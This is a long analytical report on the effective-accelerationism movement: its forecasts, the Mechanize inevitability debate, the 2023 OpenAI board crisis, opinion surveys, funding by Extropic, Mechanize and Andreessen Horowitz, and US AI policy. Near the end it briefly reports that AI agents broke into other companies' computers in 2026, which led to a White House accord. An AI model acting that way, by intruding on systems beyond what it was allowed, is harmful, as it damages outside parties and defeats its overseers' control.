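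However, a target doesn't remove technical obstacles. Intel believed in Moore's law as firmly as anyone, but it planned a new generation of chips for 2016 and couldn't make them in large numbers until 2019. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls Moore's law a "magnificent exception", because most innovators manage expectations badly. People who cite Moore's law as proof that belief drives technology are choosing an unusually successful case.

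### Telling a self-fulfilling prediction from a correct one

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people believed it and would otherwise have been false. Accuracy alone can't show this, as a simple example makes clear. Suppose a technology would improve by 10 per cent a year if nobody expected anything of it, and each percentage point of expected improvement attracts enough investment to add half a point. Then

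actual improvement = 10 + 0.5 × expected improvement

A technology might improve by 20 per cent if people expect 20 per cent, and by 30 per cent if they expect 40. The 40 per cent forecast would then be wrong, but it would speed up the technology more than the accurate 20 per cent forecast. If the technology would have improved by 20 per cent whatever anyone expected, the 20 per cent forecast would still be right but would have no effect. So whether a forecast of superhuman AI by 2027 comes true does not show whether it speeded up AI.

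Two opposite predictions can each come true if people believe them. In the classic example, which the sociologist Robert Merton gave in 1948, a sound bank collapses because its customers hear that it is collapsing and all ask for their money at once. The bank would have survived if they had believed it was safe.

To tell the cases apart, researchers need a time when beliefs changed and the technology didn't, or the reverse. Moore's 1975 forecast is a small test. He told the industry to expect yearly doubling for several more years, and progress slowed anyway, so the technology rather than the forecast determined the pace at that point. Planning documents are also evidence if companies cite the forecast in them as the reason for their spending. A forecast that came before the progress didn't necessarily cause it, because forecasters often know things that others don't. Mollick found that Moore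 usually knew what the industry was about to make a year or two before most people did.

For e/acc, the evidence would have to show that its predictions led investors or engineers to do something they wouldn't have done after simply trying ChatGPT.

### Recruiting for the inevitable

Some accelerationists also say that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone believes. The clearest recent version of this claim is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can build barriers, but these only delay the water. The paper argues that physics and economic incentives leave little room for choice, so technologies arrive in roughly the same order regardless, and AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that merely helps them.

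Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. This shows that the world didn't need Bell in particular, but not that societies have no choice, because both men worked in a country that was already spending heavily on the telegraph. A self-fulfilling prediction would leave the same evidence, since laboratories that believe the same forecast and spend money on it will also tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time.

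Luke Drago, who runs a rival start-up, points out in a reply called *Technocalvinism* that Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys but nobody there used carts. He also cites solar and wind power, which governments subsidised for years before they could compete with coal. Barnett and colleagues can answer the second example because they accept that people can choose between technologies that do the same job. They say restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match, and they give nuclear weapons as the test case. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

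Drago complains that the claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can dismiss any abandoned technology as not important enough. The complaint is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues reject human cloning as a counterexample on the grounds that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. But if a technology can be delayed for a generation and still count as "inevitable", its inevitability is no argument against a pause of a few years.

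The essay ends by advertising for software engineers, with the line "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago compares this with Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues claim that the outcome is fixed but its timing is not. They can consistently try to bring it about sooner, just as a doctor can give a patient a drug to speed a recovery that would happen anyway.

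They have more trouble with responsibility. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. If others would do it almost as soon, joining Mechanize does little harm but also little good, because the cures they promise would arrive at about the same time anyway. If joining brings the cures much closer, it also brings the dangers closer, and the people who joined share responsibility for both.

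Not everyone who believes that technology follows its own course wants it to move faster. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, accepts much of Mechanize's determinism but treats it as a reason for alarm, because governments that no longer need their citizens' work may not look after them.

It is also unclear whether the founders' views led them to start the company or the company shaped their views. In the discussion under *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant thought they had held similar views well before they started Mechanize. Another pointed to a comment by Barnett from about two years earlier, which made much the same forecast but took a noticeably different attitude to it. The company may therefore have changed how its founders felt about a future they already expected, though one old comment is weak evidence.

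### How e/acc spread

E/acc started with no budget, and its founders spread it in 2022 through posts, memes and live audio discussions on Twitter. When Andreessen and Garry Tan adopted the label in 2023, they showed their followers that rich and successful people were willing to be associated with it. By November, supporters could fill a San Francisco nightclub, with the musician Grimes as DJ.

Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out and months before Andreessen published either of his essays. E/acc therefore grew with a boom that was already under way and can't have started it, though it could still have kept the boom going or made some people bolder.

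Judging by its reception, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" seems to have attracted more attention than converts. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* called its outlook reactionary futurism, and TechCrunch asked in a headline when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person. Vitalik Buterin wrote his essay on d/acc, published a month later, partly in response to the manifesto. Hostile reviews introduced its ideas to many people who would never have read a venture capitalist's blog, but people who learn of an idea from its critics may be less likely to act on it.

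### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within five days. Many journalists described the episode as a war in which effective altruists had tried to slow AI down and lost.

This story had some basis. Two of the four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who voted with them, was also deeply worried about the dangers of advanced AI.

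But the participants mostly gave other reasons. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, wrote within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the cause wasn't concern about product safety or the pace of development. In a podcast that May, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other.

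None of these sources is neutral. OpenAI's new board commissioned the WilmerHale review and published only a summary, and the former directors had their own decision to defend. Safety was also relevant, because Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it. Still, people on opposite sides of the dispute agree that it was mainly about honesty and trust, and none of them describes a vote on how fast to develop AI.

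Pressure from employees is also a simpler explanation for Altman's return than the popularity of e/acc. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would have been in doubt without him. Altman was an awkward hero for accelerationists because six months earlier he had asked the US Senate to license powerful AI models and had signed the statement on the risk of extinction. However, he had also told Beff Jezos on Twitter that Jezos could not out-accelerate him.

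The popular account of why Altman was dismissed was mistaken, but it may still have had effects. Toner and McCauley left the board, and other companies could conclude that directors with ties to effective altruism were a risk to their business. If they did, the account helped to bring about the defeat it described, and it is about the closest thing to a hyperstition in this history.

### What studies of texts can show

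*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines the writing of AI executives and investors for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, and treats e/acc as one expression of this broader outlook. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 heads of AI companies and investment firms, found 32 suitable texts, and analysed 14 of them, written by seven people: Altman, Andreessen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

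He labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopian future or as proposing a solution other than technology. Some labels count double, and he adjusted for length, so a 2,000-word text with six double-weight sentences and four ordinary ones scores 8. Each text gets one total for sentences that favour the doctrine and another for those that go against it. Its "adherence" is the first total minus the second.

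The scores vary widely. Andreessen's two texts are extreme and almost completely one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 speech on safety policy is strongly on the other side. Ten of the 14 texts combine a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledge risks and then justify them or offer a remedy, often a technical one. Only the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" acknowledges no risks.

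Pérez-Urbina also reports that enthusiasm for technology rose after ChatGPT came out, but his sample is too small to be strong evidence of this. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before the launch and one from after it. Both became much more enthusiastic, though Pichai's first text was a newspaper article supporting regulation and his second marked a summit on AI's opportunities. He notes that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious faith in technology came after the launch. But so did ten of all 14 texts, and five picked at random would include at least four later ones about 55 per cent of the time. He has better evidence that opinions diverged. The four most enthusiastic texts and the two most critical ones all came after the launch, which would happen by chance only about 7 per cent of the time.

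Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three camps in the debate over AI risk by reading one text from each: Andreessen's manifesto for the accelerationists, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for those who fear extinction, and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, for critics of present harms. They compared the texts on the future they promote, who wins and loses, what part science plays and how much people can still decide. They conclude that stories like the ones in these texts can narrow the choices governments consider.

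That is plausible, but three texts written by campaigners can't show that any government narrowed its choices. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe earlier research that looked at policy more directly. Bareis and Katzenbach compared official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They published this in 2022, before e/acc had much of a following, so officials had picked up this language elsewhere.

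Studies like these are good at showing who used an argument and when, but they can't show whether the writer believed it or whether a reader acted on it. Pérez-Urbina says his method can't establish effects on society. To find such effects, researchers would need something like a draft law that copies a manifesto's wording, or an experiment in which some people read the manifesto and others don't. Of the 19 executives Pérez-Urbina studied, 18 didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but this is weak evidence of what they believe, since most people who lead AI companies have commercial reasons not to sign.

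### How many people want more speed

Claims about the movement's size are mostly impressions. D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that a guest on Tucker Carlson's podcast called Land "huge in Silicon Valley", but the guest was an occult researcher who also linked AI to the demons of the Book of Revelation. Jezos's follower count is also a poor guide to the movement's size, because his followers included critics, journalists and people who liked the jokes.

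Surveys of opinion about speed are more useful. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
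| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower, so wanting more speed is common among people who build AI. But only 16 per cent chose "much faster", the answer one would expect from an accelerationist, and some of them may also have wanted strict regulation. In the same survey, 70 per cent said safety research should have a higher priority. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of those who wanted faster progress also said this.

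Researchers are much less keen on stopping. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published in 2025. About 70 per cent opposed the idea that research on AGI should halt until there was a way to control AGI fully.

The American public is much more cautious. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for regulation. But Gallup got a similar result in 2025 when it asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

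The answers from researchers and the public can't be compared directly, because AI Impacts asked only about speed, while Gallup asked people to weigh speed against rules. Accelerationists would say that mentioning safety in a question invites a cautious answer. Even so, the share of Americans who chose speed over rules is small, and many of them have probably never heard of e/acc. A doctrine with so few supporters could still affect AI if they included enough of the people who decide what gets funded. General polls reach almost none of those people, and the investments they make are better evidence of what they want.

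## What professed accelerationists have funded

Few AI companies have a documented connection to accelerationism. Extropic, a chip company, has the most direct one. Guillaume Verdon founded it in 2022, the year he helped start e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The founders of Mechanize, who think all work will inevitably be automated, have also raised money to make that happen sooner. Both companies are tiny compared with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm that Marc Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz. Investors in all three may simply have expected a profit.

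### Extropic

Extropic announced its first investment round, of $14.1 million, in December 2023, within days of *Forbes* naming Verdon as Jezos. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, who had backed Uber and Coinbase, led the round, according to The Quantum Insider's *Extropic Announces $14.1 Million Seed Round, Building ‘Entropy Computer’ For Generative AI* (2023). TechPowerUp lists Garry Tan, Balaji Srinivasan and the heads of the AI company Cohere and the e-commerce company Shopify among the individual investors. Tan had put "e/acc" in his online profile that year, but the others' investments don't show that they shared Verdon's views.

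The company's announcement described a new kind of computer for generative AI and gave no philosophical reason for funding it. The investment contracts are private. American companies that raise money this way usually file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they have to report how much they raised, not why anyone invested.

Verdon's chips use thermodynamics in a more ordinary sense than the *Notes* do. A normal processor suppresses random electrical noise, then does a lot of arithmetic whenever a program needs random numbers. Extropic's circuits use the noise. Each basic unit, a "p-bit", flickers between 0 and 1, and the program sets how often it is 1. The p-bits also influence each other, and in the standard mathematics of such networks

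P(unit *i* is 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)))

Here bᵢ is the unit's own leaning, sⱼ is the present state of a neighbour, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. A unit with no leaning and no active neighbours spends half its time in state 1. If a neighbour with a connection strength of 2 switches on, that share rises to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the connections until the patterns the network produces resemble the training data.

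Tom's Hardware reported in *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* that Extropic's first prototype was superconducting, which means it worked only at extremely low temperatures. The company's present chips use standard transistors. According to Extropic (2026), by July 2026 it had tested two versions of a prototype called X0, made at different factories, but had not yet got the first clusters of its production chip, Z1, running.

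Extropic's claims about energy are much bolder. Researchers from the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that a thermodynamic computer could do some AI calculations with a ten-thousandth of the usual energy. They had described a design and run simulations, and a commercial chip seemed years away, according to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026). In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claimed a more than hundredfold energy saving over graphics processors for a family of models resembling transformers, the design behind large language models. The two figures are for different programs, so they don't conflict. Both come from Extropic or its collaborators, and no outside laboratory seems to have published a test.

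The headline figure also does not reflect a drawback of the Z1T method, which reads each p-bit many times and uses the average as a number. If the readings are independent and the p-bit is 1 half the time, the typical error after *n* readings is 0.5/√*n*. A hundred readings give a typical error of about 5 percentage points, but reducing it to half a point takes ten thousand. The chip therefore uses much more energy for precise answers than for rough ones. Extropic also proposes to split each model between Z1 and ordinary processors. If half of a model's energy use moved to a chip a hundred times as efficient, the total would fall only by about half.

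None of this makes Extropic a foolish investment, since start-up investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to pay for the rest. Normal Computing (2026), which is also developing chips that compute with physical processes, has raised more than $85 million, six times Extropic's seed round. Its investors include the venture arms of the chipmakers Samsung and Micron. They have an obvious commercial interest in chips that use less power, and Extropic's investors could have had the same one. (The US Department of Commerce has signed a non-binding letter of intent to give Extropic up to $75 million, but that would be public money and nobody has yet promised it.)

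### Mechanize

Mechanize makes practice environments for AI agents and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. It doesn't train models itself. Each environment contains a task, a working software project and a program that grades the result, and the laboratories use the grades to train their models. One engineer needs about a week to build a task, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, and most of the work is making the grader fair and hard to cheat.

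Mechanize's founders gave both a doctrinal and a commercial reason for starting the company. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that full automation could produce vast abundance and that they wanted to achieve it "as soon as possible". They also called the potential market "absurdly large", citing annual wages of about $18 trillion in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. An investor needs only the commercial reason, because a company that collected a ten-thousandth of American wages would take in $1.8 billion a year.

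Its first backers were Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, his investment partner Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a cryptocurrency fund. Gánem (2025), in *Startup Seeks To Replace All Human Labor With AI*, also names Google's Jeff Dean, who isn't on the company's own list. The company didn't say in its announcement how much they had invested.

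In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million from Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. Together they bought less than 2 per cent of the company.

These investors came from both sides of the argument about AI. D'Angelo was one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, which many accelerationists saw as an effective-altruist coup. Abramovitch, who calls himself an effective altruist, told TechCrunch that he had invested because the team was exceptional, a reason investors commonly give. Since people on both sides invested in the same company, the doctrine probably wasn't their reason for doing so.

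In August Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology. Google had an ordinary business reason for the deal because, as The Next Web explains, it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in AI that writes code. On 12 September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a *Business Insider* report that the deal was complete. Tamay Besiroglu's LinkedIn page already listed him as working at Google DeepMind from August.

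The $1.5 billion was the reported value of the whole arrangement while talks were still under way, and could include salaries and licence fees as well as payments to shareholders. Google paid the money for AI expertise, so the figure does not measure what accelerationists invested in AI.

### Andreessen Horowitz

In January 2026 a16z announced that it had raised just over $15 billion, more than twice the $7.2 billion that it raised for five funds in April 2024. Cooley's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026), from the law firm that advised it, lists the parts:

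| Fund | Size |
|---|---|
| Growth (larger investments in established start-ups) | $6.75 billion |
| Other venture strategies | $3 billion |
| Apps | $1.7 billion |
| Infrastructure | $1.7 billion |
| American Dynamism (defence, housing and supply chains) | $1.176 billion |
| Bio and health | $0.7 billion |

This was an unusually large sum for one firm. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) gives preliminary figures showing that American venture firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's $15 billion equals 23 per cent of that. The firm itself claimed just over 18 per cent, which is about its share if the $15 billion is added to the $66.1 billion total.

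None of the funds is purely for AI, and the firm doesn't normally disclose its own part of a round with several investors. It has nevertheless led or co-led some very large ones:

| Company | Product | Date | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Chatbots with personalities | March 2023 | $150 million |
| Mistral | Language models | December 2023 | About $415 million |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI models and tools | July 2025 | $2 billion |
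| Deeptune | Practice environments for AI agents | March 2026 | $43 million |
| Mind Robotics | Factory robots | 2026 | $500 million |

The Deeptune figure comes from Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*, and the Mind Robotics figure comes from EVMagz. Andreessen Horowitz also has stakes in LM Arena, which ranks AI models, and in Cursor, a coding start-up that OpenAI says SpaceX has since bought. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that the firm has invested billions in AI start-ups.

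Andreessen is a professed accelerationist. But Horowitz (2026) mentioned neither e/acc nor Andreessen's manifesto when he explained in *Why Are We Here?* why the firm had raised the money. He wrote that America has to win in technology, starting with AI and cryptocurrency, because no other country gives so many people a chance in life. He also wants the American government to adopt these technologies. This is a patriotic argument for speed, and many people who have never heard of techno-capital accept it.

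The documents that set out the terms for a16z's clients are confidential, according to the small print under Horowitz's post. But venture firms' clients are mostly pension funds, university endowments and other large investors that want a return, and American law requires the firm to act in their interest. Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026) links the fundraising to investors' growing interest in start-ups as more businesses adopt AI.

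The order of events also suggests that the doctrine had little influence on these investments. a16z led the first funding round of Databricks, which now sells data and AI software, in 2013, nine years before e/acc existed. It backed Character.AI three months before Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* and seven months before the manifesto, though his faith in technology predates both.

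In September 2024 a16z joined a $1 billion round for Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever started after he left OpenAI. He promised to sell nothing until he had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't hurry him. An accelerationist could reply that the company is still trying to build superintelligence. Even so, its advertised freedom from the market makes it an unlikely first choice for an investor guided by accelerationist doctrine. The investment is easier to explain by the company's famous researchers and the large possible return.

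Investors who name an accelerationist doctrine as their reason for investing are hard to find. The clearest case is Entrepreneur First, a London firm that helps people start companies, which drew on Vitalik Buterin's d/acc rather than e/acc. In 2024 it opened a programme called def/acc for start-ups that defend people against dangerous technology.

### The share of AI spending

A narrow count includes only companies whose founders publicly profess accelerationism. The disclosed funding rounds of two such companies, Extropic and Mechanize, total $23.2 million. That figure leaves out Mechanize's first investment, whose size is unknown, but includes money from investors who had no interest in accelerationism. A broad count also includes a16z.

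The $15 billion in the broad count is money that clients have promised, and a venture fund usually takes about three years to invest it. Deeptune's $43 million and Mind Robotics' $500 million should not be added, because a16z's share of those rounds comes out of its funds and the rest belongs to other investors. Mechanize's income doesn't count either, because the laboratories paid it out of money their own investors or customers had already supplied.

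These sums can be compared with two totals. Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding, counted about $200 billion of investment in AI start-ups worldwide in 2025, though other trackers define "AI" differently. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together had capital expenditure of about $410 billion that year. They planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Adding the two totals would count some money twice, because start-ups spend much of their investors' money on renting the big companies' computers.

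In July, Amazon raised its plan for 2026 to about $220 billion, *Fortune* reported, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. The four companies' total is now probably around $750 billion. The table keeps the lower figure, so it slightly overstates the accelerationists' share.

| Who counts | Sum in a year | Share of private AI investment, 2025 | Share of capital expenditure, 2025 | Share of capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
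|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropic and Mechanize | $23 million | 0.01% | 0.006% | 0.003% |
| Also a16z's Apps and Infrastructure funds, over three years | $1.2 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Also the rest of a16z's new funds, over three years | $5 billion | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, if a16z spent it all in one year | $15 billion | 7.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% |

The first row counts three years of fundraising as a single year, and the amount is still tiny compared with what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. At the planned rate, they would spend $23 million about every 17 minutes and the equivalent of a16z's entire $15 billion in just over a week.

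The broad rows overstate AI funding by including money that a16z will put into cryptocurrency, medicines and housing. They also leave out what the firm raised in 2024, which it is probably still investing. Adding those funds at the same three-year rate would take the yearly sum to $7.4 billion, or 3.7 per cent of private AI investment. Y Combinator, which Garry Tan runs, puts $500,000 into each of several hundred start-ups a year, which might add another $300 million. The capital expenditure figures also include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. If only three quarters of the total went on AI, the shares in the last two columns would rise by a third.

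Adjustments of this size do not change the share much. It becomes large only if the count includes the big laboratories or the four companies themselves, on the grounds that they also want AI to move fast. But they have commercial reasons to want that, and their leaders have generally not adopted the doctrine. Altman once joked with Jezos about who could accelerate faster, but that is weak evidence for counting all of OpenAI's money.

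Even the broad share probably overstates how much professed accelerationists added to AI investment, because it counts all the money they handle, including money that other investors would have supplied. Accel co-led the Mind Robotics round, for example, and would presumably have found another partner if a16z had stayed away. If other investors would have supplied four fifths of the $5 billion, the addition would be $1 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of private AI investment. The part due to the doctrine rather than the hope of profit would be smaller still.

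### Could a small share matter?

Accelerationists can reasonably reply that a well-timed investment can matter far more than its share of total funding suggests. A young company may die without its first million dollars, whereas Microsoft will build its data centres whatever any one investor does. A famous backer may also attract other investors, and a bold mission may attract engineers.

For the narrow group to account for even 1 per cent of a year's private AI investment, each dollar that went into Extropic and Mechanize would have had to bring in about 85 more from people who would otherwise have kept their money out of AI. The broad group already handles more than 1 per cent, so its effect depends on whether anyone would have replaced it.

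The economist Sabrina Howell measured the effect of early money by studying small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Officials ranked the applicants and funded those above a cut-off, so she could compare companies just above it with very similar ones just below. A first grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. The same test would work for a16z or Tan if they published lists of the start-ups they had nearly funded. If those companies mostly raised the money elsewhere and did equally well, the investors' early support made little difference.

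Howell also concluded that the grants helped by paying for prototypes, not by impressing investors with government approval. That is slight evidence against signalling, though a famous venture firm may impress investors more than a government department does. David Hsu studied start-ups with offers from several investors and found that founders accepted a price 10 to 14 per cent lower for their shares to get a firm with a better reputation. a16z's reputation surely gives it a similar advantage, but the firm earned that reputation through investments such as Facebook and Airbnb, long before e/acc. To credit the doctrine, researchers would have to show that start-ups backed by a professed accelerationist raised money more easily after 2023 than start-ups whose backers were equally well known but had never used the label.

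Employees' earlier jobs would help show whether accelerationism has brought new people into AI. Mechanize's founders were already in the field, at Epoch AI, a research group that measures the abilities of AI models. If most of their 35 staff also came from AI companies, Mechanize mostly moved talent within the field, and Google's deal has since moved some of it again. If they came from banks or game studios and say they joined because of the mission, that would suggest the doctrine attracts new people, though 35 is few compared with the thousands at the large laboratories.

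Share of spending is the worst guide to possible effect in the case of Extropic. If its chips ran useful models on a hundredth of the energy, laboratories that can't get enough electricity would buy them at once, and the $14.1 million would have been very well spent. To test this, an outside laboratory would have to run the same task on a Z1 system and on current graphics processors, require equally good answers from both, and measure each complete system's electricity use, including the ordinary processors that Z1 needs.

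## Regulation, public programmes and elections

A few rich accelerationists could change more through politics than through investment, because an election campaign costs far less than a data centre and one law can bind every AI company in a country. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the American government has done much of what they asked for, though shareholders in AI companies and people worried about China asked for most of it too.

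### Who came into government

None of the officials in charge of AI policy seems to have called himself an effective accelerationist while in office, though some came from Andreessen's firm, a16z. Sriram Krishnan had recently left the firm when Trump made him a senior White House adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, its first employee, took over the government's personnel office in July 2025. Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that after the 2024 election he had spent about half his time at Trump's house in Florida. In March 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Andreessen is the clearest case of a professed accelerationist with an official role, but the council can only give advice.

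David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, had more influence over decisions. He disliked "doomers" as much as e/acc's founders did, but for a different reason. In August 2025 he wrote that doomers had been wrong to expect a "rapid take-off", in which one AI improves itself and leaves the others behind. He was pleased to see no sign of the technocapital singularity that Jezos wants to reach sooner.

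Vice-President JD Vance comes closest to voicing the doctrine. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later, at an a16z conference, he called himself a "proud member of both tribes", meaning techno-optimists and populists. His populism sets him apart from the founders of Mechanize, who regard it as settled that AI will automate away people's jobs, an idea he had rejected in Paris.

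Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, claims that accelerationism holds together the alliance between Trump and the technology billionaires. He traces the idea from Land to a fellow neoreactionary, the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wanted to dismiss every government employee, and then to DOGE, the team under Elon Musk that cut the federal workforce in 2025. DOGE's cuts do resemble Yarvin's proposal, and Vance had spoken approvingly of Yarvin's ideas in 2021. But Metcalf cites no official who explained a decision in these terms. He also defines accelerationism as hastening the collapse of existing institutions, which fits DOGE much better than it fits a policy of building data centres. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development.

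Vance is still in office, but Musk left the government in May 2025. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton made his career in financial law and has no obvious connection to accelerationism.

### The reasons in the orders

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans complained that the order hindered innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, along with dozens of other orders that he collectively called unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical.

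Three days later Trump signed a replacement. It made American "dominance" in AI official policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for systems without "ideological bias". Trump's reasons were therefore partly ideological, but they concerned left-wing bias in software, which hardly comes up in the *Notes*.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 with more than ninety measures. Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed its introduction, which describes a race for global dominance whose winner will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The plan proposed fewer permit requirements for data centres and less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules. It also proposed tighter controls on chip exports, government tests of powerful models for national-security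 risks, and research into how AI systems work inside. An accelerationist could welcome perhaps half of these proposals, but the rest involve the state choosing the direction of AI development and holding back a rival.

The reasons officials state are weak evidence of their motives. An official converted by the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" would still write about China, because members of Congress respond to arguments about China and not to arguments about thermodynamics. Andreessen uses the China argument himself. But the texts make it hard to attribute these decisions to the doctrine, since the commercial and military reasons would have been enough without it.

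### The attempt to override the states

With no national law on AI safety, states began to write their own. Accelerationists and most large AI companies wanted federal preemption, a national law or rule that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause contained no safety standards to replace those laws. Its supporters in Congress argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

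The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who moved the amendment, worried about children and musicians in Tennessee whose voices AI could copy. These conservative objections explain why the moratorium lost so badly in a Senate that Trump's party controlled. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

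In December Trump acted without Congress, signing an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Trump wrote that America was in a race with adversaries, that fifty different sets of rules were especially hard on start-ups, and that a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms could force ideological bias into models. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or state legislators gave in to pressure and repealed them.

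The campaign group Demand Progress said that by June 2026 Trump and Republican leaders were again pressing Congress for preemption (Radio Free, 2026). Congress had still not passed it by the November elections.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

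These promises rest on worries about safety, which is odd for a victory for accelerationism. But the companies police themselves, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. Jezos and bayeslord could probably accept an auditor whom a company chooses and pays, since they objected to officials who direct the process from above.

### Public money for science

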